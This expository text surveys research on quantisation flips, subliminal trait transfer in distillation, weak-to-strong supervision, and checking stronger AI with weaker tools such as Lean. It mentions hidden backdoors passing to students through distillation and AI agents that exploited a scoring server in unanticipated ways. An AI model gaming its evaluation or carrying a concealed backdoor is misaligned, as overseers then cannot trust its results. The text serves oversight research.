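Engineers can also make a language model cheaper to run without training a new one. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer binary digits, for instance 4 instead of 16. The quantised model usually scores close to the original on standard tests, but its individual answers often differ, even though one would expect a model made from the original's own weights to be a much closer copy than a distilled student.

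Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, compared models before and after quantisation on seven multiple-choice and similar tests. Accuracy changed by at most about 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers call these changes *flips*. The count leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would raise it by 43 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question.

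The two kinds of flip nearly cancel out, which seems odd because any change to a right answer makes it wrong, while a random change to a wrong answer may just produce another wrong one. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the model's lead, the gap in probability between its two most probable options. As with the aircraft advisories, small errors change an answer only if the lead is small. Wrong answers tend to have smaller leads, so they tend to change more often.

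For one 70-billion-parameter model, 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers on MMLU and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones. At these rates, a model that answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly would lose 30 right answers and change 53 wrong ones. If between a third and a half of those 53 became correct, it would gain 18 to 26 right answers. Its score would fall by only 0.4 to 1.2 points, although 83 answers had changed.

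Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, made similar measurements on newer models. The table shows their results for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, with two kinds of 4-bit quantisation. The mixed kind keeps more digits for the most sensitive weights. The split between the two directions can be calculated from the published accuracies and the total share of flips.

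| Model and method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, mixed | 77.3% | 77.1% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0.052 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, uniform | 77.3% | 77.2% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.215 |
| Teuken-7B, mixed | 68.9% | 69.2% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 0.136 |
| Teuken-7B, uniform | 68.9% | 68.7% | 2.5% | 2.3% | 0.560 |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 78.8% | 77.6% | 2.2% | 1.0% | 0.009 |
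| Mistral-7B, uniform | 78.8% | 76.9% | 3.0% | 1.1% | 0.030 |

Uniform quantisation lowered Teuken's accuracy by 0.2 points but flipped 89 of its 1,838 answers. For LLaMA, the two quantisation methods look equally accurate, but the uniform one flipped 1.5 times as many answers as the other.

The last column is the *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one model's prediction of the next word into the other's. For the cat picture, it is 0.074 at a temperature of 1. The distance works well for comparing versions of the same model, but not different models. Mistral has the smallest distances in the table but the largest losses of accuracy. One likely reason is that the distance covers every word the model might produce next, including many unrelated to the answer options.

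A low number of flips can mislead too. Qamar and colleagues found that two small models answered "true" to every question on one test. Both scored 62.2 per cent before and after every degree of quantisation, with no flips, because their answers did not depend on the questions.

None of these measures reliably shows whether the changes are improvements. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026) writes the score of a compressed model as

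original's score + *v*(2*f* − 1) / *N*,

where *N* is the number of questions, *v* the number of flips and *f* the share of flips that correct an error. With 40 flips in 1,000 questions, the score stays the same if *f* is a half and falls by 2 points if *f* is a quarter. Divergence from the original consistently predicted *v*, but it predicted *f* only for some tasks and levels of quality.

Dutta and colleagues accept that accuracy may be enough if users only need a certain level of it on a task much like the test. Other uses depend on getting the same answers as before. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives as examples stored answers that must remain valid and tests that compare one model version with the next. For these uses, even a change from a wrong answer to a right one is a deviation.

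Longer answers leave more room for differences. On multi-step school mathematics problems, Dutta and colleagues found flips in 12 to 30 per cent of cases for two common methods. In conversations graded by GPT-4, most methods lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by about 5 per cent, although its accuracy on the standard tests had barely changed.

### Copying more than the outputs show

Students can also acquire traits that do not appear in their training data. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues describe the main experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). The researchers told a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait, then trained a second copy of the same model on the remaining numbers. The student then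 tended to say owls when asked for its favourite animal.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the two models share at the start. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose the teacher and the student begin with the same weights, and acquiring the trait shifts the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let *J* list how much the output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *J* · Δ. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by η(*J* · Δ)*J*, where η is a small positive number. The part of this step that points in the direction of Δ is proportional to

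η(*J* · Δ)*J* · Δ = η(*J* · Δ)²,

which is never negative. Training on any output of the teacher, even random-looking numbers, therefore tends to pull the student towards the teacher's weights, and the trait comes with them. If the student starts from different weights, its *J* is different as well, and the result can be positive or negative.

When Stanton and colleagues gave a student the same random starting weights as its teacher, agreement was 77.1 per cent, compared with 77.2 per cent for other starting weights. This seems to contradict the argument, but the argument only holds for small shifts, and their teacher had moved far from its starting weights during training. In the owl experiment, both models begin as the same fully trained model, which is closer to the case of Stanton's students that started near the teacher's final weights and matched it almost perfectly.

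Blank and colleagues found that instructing a model to love an animal acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to the model's internal values. The student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the student's training numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector did not make the model prefer the animal, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

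### Do the models need to share their starting weights?

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show that subliminal learning does not strictly require a teacher and student built on the same model. They trained thousands of small students on number sequences and compared each with control students whose teachers had no preference. For about a year before that, researchers had believed that a shared model was necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that only models with this shared base connect the same biases to the same patterns of numbers.

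| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, texts in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, texts in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

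The rise is the increase in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite animal. Transfer occurred in every row, but without shared starting weights it was rare and usually slight. The medians exclude students that failed to beat the controls, so a typical student changed less than the medians. Still, one student with different starting weights and order gained 61 points.

Sharing a base model mattered much less when students learned from soft labels, the teacher's probabilities for each next word. Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for teacher-student pairs built on the same model. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a slightly higher probability in many places, even in texts that never mention bears, and the student learns this directly from the soft labels. When the researchers removed animal names from the comparison in a follow-up test, transfer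 dropped sharply. Between two models of different sizes, it almost disappeared in one direction.

Other conditions remain in dispute. Blank and colleagues observed subliminal learning when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, but not when they trained the whole model. Tang and colleagues observed it with whole-model training, though in a much smaller model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect weakens or vanishes when the standing instruction at the start of a conversation differs between training and testing. The effect is therefore real but fragile, and most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small or medium-sized models.

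Picking up a teacher's preference for an animal is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have transferred hidden backdoors in the same way. Filtering the training data for suspicious content is therefore not enough, and anyone who uses a model as a teacher has to trust the whole model, not only the outputs they have read. Choosing a student from a different model family should reduce the risk when the student learns from the teacher's text, but it offers less protection when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities.

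*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for finding and blocking a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. The experiments used a single 7-billion-parameter model. The method also assumes that the teacher shows the trait in every task, which would not be true of a backdoor that activates only on a secret signal.

A network that learns directly from a lookup table or rule base avoids this problem, because the original encodes no preferences beyond its entries or rules and shares no weights with the student.

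### What the student leaves behind

Distillation also loses abilities that the main test does not measure. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) collects examples from earlier research. A student may match its teacher's accuracy but give less reliable confidence estimates, handle unusual inputs less well, or be worse at recognising when it should decline to answer. Training compares the student with the teacher only on certain outputs for certain inputs, so nothing forces them to match elsewhere.

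In one of these examples, researchers tested models that analyse computer code. They rewrote programs without changing what the programs do, and checked whether teacher and student still behaved alike. The test found differences in up to 62 per cent of cases, which a comparison of accuracy had missed. Under deliberate attacks, the students' performance fell by up to 285 per cent more than the teachers'. Both figures are the worst results found.

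Wang recommends that developers decide before distillation which of the teacher's abilities the new use requires, test each one in the situations where it matters, and publish what the student has lost. For a medical assistant, the tests would include cases with missing information, where the right response is to refer the patient to a doctor. Closer copying can help with some of these abilities. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student with the highest fidelity always had the most reliable confidence, though it was not always the most accurate.

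Losing some of the teacher's abilities can be an advantage if the teacher has a dangerous one that its developers have trained it not to show. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has that ability in its weights, but a student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs convey, so it can't learn an ability that never affects them. This is a good reason to prefer a fresh network, but subliminal learning shows that outputs can convey more than they appear to, so the developers still have to test the student for the ability.

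## Can a weaker trusted model specify what a stronger one should do?

Distillation usually copies a large model into a smaller one. Researchers who study how people could oversee very capable AI systems do the reverse, training a more capable model on labels from a small model that people have tested and trust. The small model, called a *weak supervisor*, stands in for people who have to judge work they could not do themselves. Engineers could also check the stronger model's answers against the small model's, as they would with an old rule base. But people want the stronger model because it is better, and where it is better, its answers have to differ from the small model's.

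### How much two unequal models can agree

Suppose a weak supervisor answers 70 per cent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a strong model answers 90 per cent. Both can be right on at most 70 per cent of the questions and both wrong on at most 10 per cent, so they agree on at most 80 per cent. In general, if the two models are right on shares *a* and *b* of the questions,

agreement ≤ 1 − |*a* − *b*|.

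A specification that required 85 per cent agreement with this supervisor would therefore exclude every model with accuracy above 85 per cent.

As with any reference that contains errors, the rate of agreement with the weaker model does not show whether the stronger model's disagreements are improvements. If the weaker model is right on 70 per cent of the questions and the two agree on 80 per cent, the stronger model could be right on anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. Narrowing this range requires information beyond the two models' answers, such as correct answers to some of the questions.

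### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn more from a weak supervisor than the supervisor's labels contain. They worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. The experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model, which means training it further on one task, using correct answers. This is the weak supervisor.
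2. The weak supervisor labels new examples.
3. The researchers fine-tune a large model, the student, on those labels.
4. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the *strong ceiling*.

They score the student by the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 70 per cent, the student 80 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered 50 per cent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Ordinary distillation aims for a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly. As the research group EleutherAI points out, such a student would score 0 on this measure, because it would copy the supervisor's flaws too.

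The results depended heavily on the task. The reward model in the last row predicts which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, and developers use such scores to train chatbots.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss that favours the student's own answers |
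| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Going through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student on the text of the chatbot answers, without the preferences |

Student models beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but that is a low bar. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same large model before any fine-tuning, so training on weak labels had damaged an ability the model already had.

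### A loss that favours the student's own answers

The largest improvement on the language questions came from a change to the training target. Let *w* be the probability of "yes" in the weak label. Let *h* be 1 if the student's own probability of "yes" is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The student then trains towards

(1 − α) · *w* + α · *h*.

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of the training.

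Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a 40 per cent probability and the student gives it 80. Simple training pulls the student towards 40, which would change its answer to "no". With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training makes the student more confident in its "yes". With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this loss raised the typical share recovered from about 25 per cent to nearly 80.

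Once α reaches 0.75, the target for a question that the student counts as a "yes" is at least 0.75, whatever the weak label. A weak label can still lower the student's confidence, but it can't move the target to the opposite answer. The student therefore learns what the task is from the weak supervisor early in training, after which the supervisor largely stops serving as the standard.

The method also needs outside knowledge of how the data is balanced. Burns and colleagues had balanced theirs evenly, so they could set the threshold to count half the examples in each batch as "yes". The loss also made results slightly worse for the smaller students. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) starts from the related idea that the use of weak labels should depend on whether the strong model can already answer correctly.

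### How far students copy their supervisors' errors

If a student agrees with its supervisor more often than the supervisor is right, the two must share some wrong answers. If the supervisor is right 70 per cent of the time and the student agrees with it 85 per cent of the time, they share errors on at least 15 per cent of the questions, which is half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found that students given simple training agreed with the supervisor noticeably more often than it was right. The modified loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the cases where it worked best, students agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels they had trained on.

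Copying increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the reward-modelling task first rose and then fell, before the student had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 more points of the gap on that task and about 15 more on the language questions, but finding that moment requires correct answers.

Burns and colleagues expect that simple training on unlimited weak labels would lead the strong model to imitate the weak one perfectly, including its errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) makes a similar objection formally. In its framework, a model trained on weak labels does not converge to the truth as the data grows. The paper also reports a test in which GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from weak models.

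Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues relate this to the finding by Stanton and colleagues that networks often fail to match a teacher even when they are large enough to do so. Imperfect copying is a problem in ordinary distillation, but here it allows the student to outperform its supervisor.

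The gains also depend on the kind of errors in the weak labels. In one test, Burns and colleagues replaced the weak labels with correct ones, then flipped enough of them at random to match the original error rate. Random errors have no pattern to learn, and the student was far more accurate than its labels. When they built a supervisor whose answers the student could reproduce exactly, the student improved little on the supervisor.

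An extreme version of this test added the supervisor's verdict to every question, in a sentence like "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". The student could then imitate the supervisor just by reading the question. The share recovered fell from around 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent with simple training, and from around 80 per cent to 4.6 per cent with the modified loss.

### How the experiment differs from human oversight

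That last test is artificial, but Burns and colleagues worry that the real problem may resemble it. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, since they learn from human writing, and a model trained on human judgments may simply learn to predict those judgments. The strong models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models. People's mistakes may also be structured differently from a small network's.

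Their other main caveat is that the strong models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks. An ability that no human text demonstrates may be harder to bring out with weak labels. To test this, they had an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervise a classifier built on a network trained on unlabelled pictures. AlexNet was right on 56.6 per cent of pictures and the student on 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9 per cent, so the student recovered 41.5 per cent of the gap. At least for pictures, then, the gains don't come only from earlier exposure to the answers.

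The researchers also had the correct answers throughout, and used them to train the weak supervisors and to compare methods during development. They held out their largest model and about half the language tasks from development. Nobody can compute the performance gap recovered for a task whose answers can't be checked.

### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give conditions under which disagreement with the supervisor guarantees an improvement. Let *f\** be the correct function, *w* the weak supervisor and *s* the student, and let *d* be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs. Their theorem is

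*d(s, f\*)* ≤ *d(w, f\*)* − *d(s, w)*.

In words, the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between them.

Suppose two equally common inputs both have the correct output 3. The strong student's earlier training leads it to treat them as the same case, so it can only give both the same output. The weak supervisor outputs 2 for one and 5 for the other. The student gets closest to these labels, in mean squared error, by outputting their average, 3.5, for both. The supervisor's error is (1² + 2²) / 2 = 2.5, and the mean squared disagreement between student and supervisor is 1.5² = 2.25. The student's error is 0.5² = 0.25, which equals the supervisor's error minus the disagreement.

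The proof is geometric. The student is the closest point to the weak supervisor in the set of functions the strong model can learn. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If this set is convex and contains the correct function, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct function meet at an angle of 90 degrees or more, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

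The assumption that the student can represent the correct function matters most. The table varies the example:

| Correct outputs | Weak labels | Student | Supervisor's error | Disagreement | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 and 5 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 and 3.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 and 3 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

The first two rows have the same labels, student and disagreement. The disagreement is all improvement in the first row but all damage in the second, because there the two inputs need different outputs and the student cannot produce them. In the third row every assumption holds, but the supervisor makes a consistent error that the student can represent, so the student copies it in full.

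Charikar and colleagues observed the same reversal in simulations. When they swapped the strong and weak networks, disagreement measured how much accuracy the student had lost. This also happened without a swap when the networks had little data for their initial training, because the smaller network then learned more useful features. So a larger model is not always the stronger one in the sense the theorem requires.

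The theorem also assumes squared error, unlimited data and a convex set of functions. The set is convex if engineers train only the last linear layer of a network, but generally not if they train the whole network. Charikar and colleagues extend the result to finite data and imperfect students by adding error terms, which can be large. They predicted chemical properties from three data sets with eight weak supervisors each, and in all 24 cases the student's average error exceeded the limit calculated without those terms. In five cases that limit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The limit was still useful for ranking students, since it identified the best one on two of the three data sets. But calculating it requires the supervisor's true error, which can only be measured against correct answers.

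Without these assumptions much less is certain. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, use a bound in which disagreement counts against the student:

student's error ≤ (√(supervisor's error) + √(disagreement))².

For a supervisor's error of 2.5 and a disagreement of 2.25, this allows an error of up to 9.5, whereas the theorem guarantees 0.25.

*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, with an extra error term when the set of functions is not convex. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang et al., 2024) uses a different argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that students improve on their supervisors when the supervisors' mistakes are hard for the students to fit. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random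 Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues) shows that the effect can arise in simple networks just because the student is larger, but also that the possible gain has limits.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that the ambiguity in the first two rows of the table is unavoidable without correct answers. The proof constructs two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students. In one, training on one supervisor's labels increases the error by 1, and in the other, training on the same labels reduces it by 3. Any procedure that uses only the unlabelled inputs and the models must misjudge at least one of them half the time or more, however much data it has.

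### Tests with newer models

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, used the Llama and Qwen families to train reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion. They trained each larger model on one of six data sets of human preferences and also tested it on two others of the same kind (helpfulness, for instance).

They conclude that success on the training data set can hide failure elsewhere, but their results are more encouraging than that suggests. With simple training on weak labels, students beat their supervisors in 9 of 12 cases on the training data set and in 22 of 24 on the others. On average, the students fell 1.0 point short of the strong ceiling on the training data set and 6.4 points short on the others. Weak labels account for only 1.15 of those 6.4 points. The rest remained when the strong model trained on correct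 labels, so most of the shortfall comes from differences in preferences between data sets. A method that keeps the student's internal values close to those of the original large model reduced the shortfall from 6.4 to 5.5 points.

This study also shows that the performance gap recovered can be unstable when the larger model is hardly stronger than its supervisor at the task. On one data set, the strong ceiling was only about 0.26 points above the supervisor's accuracy. A Qwen student that was 0.45 points more accurate than its supervisor therefore scored 173 per cent, while another method that lost 3.4 points scored −1,315 per cent.

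*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across images, text and preferences, stronger student models often ended up less accurate than their weak supervisors when the kind of data changed.

A supervisor's systematic errors can prevent a stronger student from improving on it. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study supervisors that rely on a misleading clue, such as the background of a photograph, because few of their training examples contradict it. If the share of such exceptions is the same in the supervisor's and the student's data, the student improves on its supervisor once it has enough labels. If the shares differ, the gain shrinks with the square of the difference. A difference of 40 percentage points reduces the gain 16 times as much as a difference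 of 10, and the student may not improve at all. Retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident helped.

A strong model can also make confident mistakes where its weak supervisor gives no clear answer. Osooli and colleagues measured how many of a strong model's errors were of this kind. With a margin of 0.1, an error counted if the strong model gave the right answer a probability below 40 per cent and the weak model gave it between 40 and 60 per cent. They call this "blind-spot deception", though the measure does not test for intent to deceive. Across four training methods, such mistakes were most strongly associated with how widely the strong model's scores varied. This variation could serve as a warning sign, but the association does not show which answers are wrong.

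In 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which a model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving known methods and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97 per cent at a cost of about $18,000.

This is weaker evidence for weak supervision than it looks, because the agents could repeatedly submit methods to a server that scored them against the correct answers. Those answers therefore influenced the choice of method, even if the student trained only on weak labels. According to Anthropic's technical account, the agents also exploited the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. The Decoder reported in its headline that the results "vanished in production".

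### Combining several weak supervisors

If supervisors make different mistakes, combining the supervisors should produce better labels. *EnsemW2S* (2025) did this for a student with 7 billion parameters and raised its accuracy by 2.0 to 3.2 points on three sets of questions. When the training questions were easier than the test questions, the gains were 1.2 to 2.4 points. But the combined weak models were about as accurate as a strong student trained on weak labels, so much of the benefit may come from the better labels rather than from anything the strong model added.

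Jeon and colleagues' method, RAVEN, learns how much weight to give each supervisor while it trains the student. It gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors and beat the alternatives by over 30 per cent on unfamiliar kinds of data.

However, choosing the most accurate supervisor does not always produce the most accurate student. In the example with the two inputs, a supervisor that outputs 4 for both has an error of 1, while the supervisor that outputs 2 and 5 has an error of 2.5. But the first supervisor's student also outputs 4 and has an error of 1, while the second supervisor's student has an error of 0.25. Li and Cai show that weighting supervisors by their own errors can be arbitrarily worse than weighting them by the errors that the student inherits.

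Finding the right weights again takes some correct answers, but perhaps not many. In Li and Cai's theory, the number needed depends on how many questions about the supervisors remain open, not on the size of the student. There is always at least one fewer open question than there are supervisors. The theory covers only students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, so it does not apply to a fully fine-tuned language model.

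### Which conditions for a specification does a weak model meet?

In some respects a weak model is a more convenient reference than a table or a rule base, since it has no gaps.

| Condition | Published lookup table | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an output for any input | After rounding to the grid | Yes |
| Gives the same output each time | Yes | Yes, if random sampling is switched off |
| Is available for new questions | Yes | Yes |
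| Has evidence in its favour | Simulated encounters | Accuracy on questions with known answers |
| Defines what counts as correct | Yes, where a standard requires its outputs | No |

The last row changes what engineers can do with a disagreement. A safety net that stores the table's advisory wherever a network differs from it makes the system comply with the standard, but storing the weak supervisor's answer at every disagreement would reduce a strong model's accuracy from 90 per cent to the supervisor's 70 per cent. Equivalence checking would be no more useful, because most of the counterexamples would be improvements on the supervisor's answers. Two models with these accuracies disagree on 20 to 40 per cent of yes-or-no questions, and the strong model is right in at least three-quarters of those cases.

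Engineers could use a weak model as the standard where it is reliable and ignore it elsewhere. Burns and colleagues tried training students on just the 5 to 20 per cent of weak labels with the highest confidence. This helped when the supervisor was right about 60 per cent of the time, but not when it was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time. They also trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions, the best labels that a supervisor reliable only on easy cases could provide. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

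## What can a trusted weaker system still check in a stronger one?

A weak supervisor has to answer a question itself to produce a label. A checker has the easier job of accepting or rejecting another system's answer. Suppose a strong system factors 8,051 as 83 times 97. A pocket calculator can confirm this with one multiplication, although finding the factors would take many attempts. A checker can also accept several answers to the same question, including ones its designers never thought of. The limit on how often two models of unequal accuracy can agree therefore doesn't apply to a checker.

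The control envelope for a car on cruise control is a checker of this kind, and so was Carlini's test of whether the compiled Linux kernel worked. Mathematical proof is the clearest case, because a small program can check proofs it could never have found.

### A small program that checks long proofs

Lean is a language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, whether a student, a professor or an AI system wrote it.

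On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, with a Lean version. This statement concerns two functions of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, the two still differ only in the signs of their terms. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparably fast method.

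Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post. Anthropic's proof shows that any calculation of the permanent of an *n* × *n* table by additions and multiplications needs at least

2^(*c* · (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for large *n*, where *c* is a positive constant. A polynomial such as *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* · log *n*), so the bound overtakes it once *c* · (log *n*)^(1/3) exceeds *k*. That happens eventually for every *k*, so no polynomial number of operations is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's proof has a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

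The Chinese newspaper report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) describes how a research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof that VP≠VNP, wrote the paper and translated the proof into Lean. The paper has 70 pages and the Lean version has 73,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), and OpenAI's Lean version has 440,000 lines. Anthropic's models also produced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that month, which has 17.4 million lines according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A person reading one line per second for 40 hours a week would need more than two years to finish it.

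Nobody has to read those lines to know that they prove the formal statement. A more capable author can write a longer or stranger proof, but that doesn't make a false step more likely to pass. Aaronson considers the Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs much stronger evidence of correctness than a journal would normally require.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Lean cannot determine whether the theorem in the code is the one people had in mind. 新智元 points out that a definition may differ from the usual one, or a condition may be missing. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) likewise treats this mismatch, rather than bugs in Lean, as the main concern.

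The heater from the first section shows how this can go wrong. The intended theorem is that the network's output is within 0.5 of the old rule's for every temperature *T* with 10 ≤ *T* and *T* ≤ 25. If someone swaps the two numbers and writes 25 ≤ *T* and *T* ≤ 10, no temperature meets both conditions. The statement is then true of every network, however bad, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

Lean's conventions can also cause a mistake that is harder to notice. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. If an engineer stored the heater's outputs as natural numbers and required "original minus network" to be small, a network whose output was far too high would pass. The proof would be sound, but it would only rule out outputs that are far too low, when the engineer meant to rule out both.

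For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to check, among other things, how the code defines a circuit. The usual definition lets a circuit calculate an intermediate result once and use it many times. If the code counted the result again at each use, the theorem would cover a more restricted kind of calculation and be much weaker. The reader also has to know what the correct statement implies. Fortnow stresses that VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle whether P = NP, the more famous question about ordinary computers, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than the circuits in that question.

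People still have far less to read. For one 2026 release of ten mathematical results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to check, compared with 249 pages of text. Readers also have to check the definitions behind those statements, but not the proofs.

A mismatch is less serious when the Lean code proves the intended statement by a different argument from the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) describes a test where a user gave ChatGPT-6 a faulty argument about the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a valid proof that used a different argument. In another test, it replaced a correct argument with a different correct one. Passing Lean's check therefore doesn't show that the written argument is right, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from it or reuse its method.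 But if the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is true whichever valid proof the code contains. Aaronson expects people to cite small differences between code and paper as reasons to reject the VP ≠ VNP proofs, but such differences alone are not good reasons.

Writing out every step of a proof formally can also be laborious. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of a short, well-known proof that needs *n*^*k* / 2^*n* to be below 1. With *k* = 2 this fails for *n* = 2, 3 and 4, so a formal proof has to treat short inputs separately, which the usual version ignores. It is harder to prove formally that a computer can combine some strings of binary digits quickly, a step so obvious that the original post on the proof never mentioned it. An AI system that writes the formal proof takes over most of this work.

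A proof checker works only on claims that somebody can state formally. It doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving, or anything else the model wrote or did. A proof it rejects may be nearly right, and the theorem may still be true.

### Checking a formula with random numbers

Some answers are easy to check even without a written proof. Suppose a strong model rewrites a long algebraic formula *f* as a shorter one, *g*, using only additions and multiplications. A weak program can insert random numbers into both and compare the results. Fortnow cites the theorem behind this method, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma. If *f* and *g* differ as polynomials, the difference has some degree *d*, and a test with numbers drawn at random from a set of size *s* misses it with a probability of at most

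*d* / *s*.

For degree 100 and a set of a million numbers, the chance of missing a difference is at most 1 in 10,000 with one test and 1 in 100 million with two independent tests. The weak program can run these tests without any information about how the strong model found *g*.

Random tests can reliably tell two different low-degree polynomials apart, because their difference can equal zero at only a small share of the points in a large enough grid. Random tests give no such guarantee for ReLU networks, which can be identical everywhere except in a tiny region. A strong model's answers to ordinary questions rarely have the kind of structure that makes random tests this powerful.

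### Choosing among a trusted policy's actions

When no checker can recognise a good answer, engineers can still limit how far a strong system departs from a trusted one. A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer*, a system that chooses among the actions a trusted policy might take, in a paper presented in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked. The trusted policy could be a model of what people would do, or a weaker AI model. The procedure is:

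1. Rank the trusted policy's actions by a score, which may come from the strong model.
2. Keep the best-scoring actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the trusted policy's probability.
3. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the trusted policy's probabilities.

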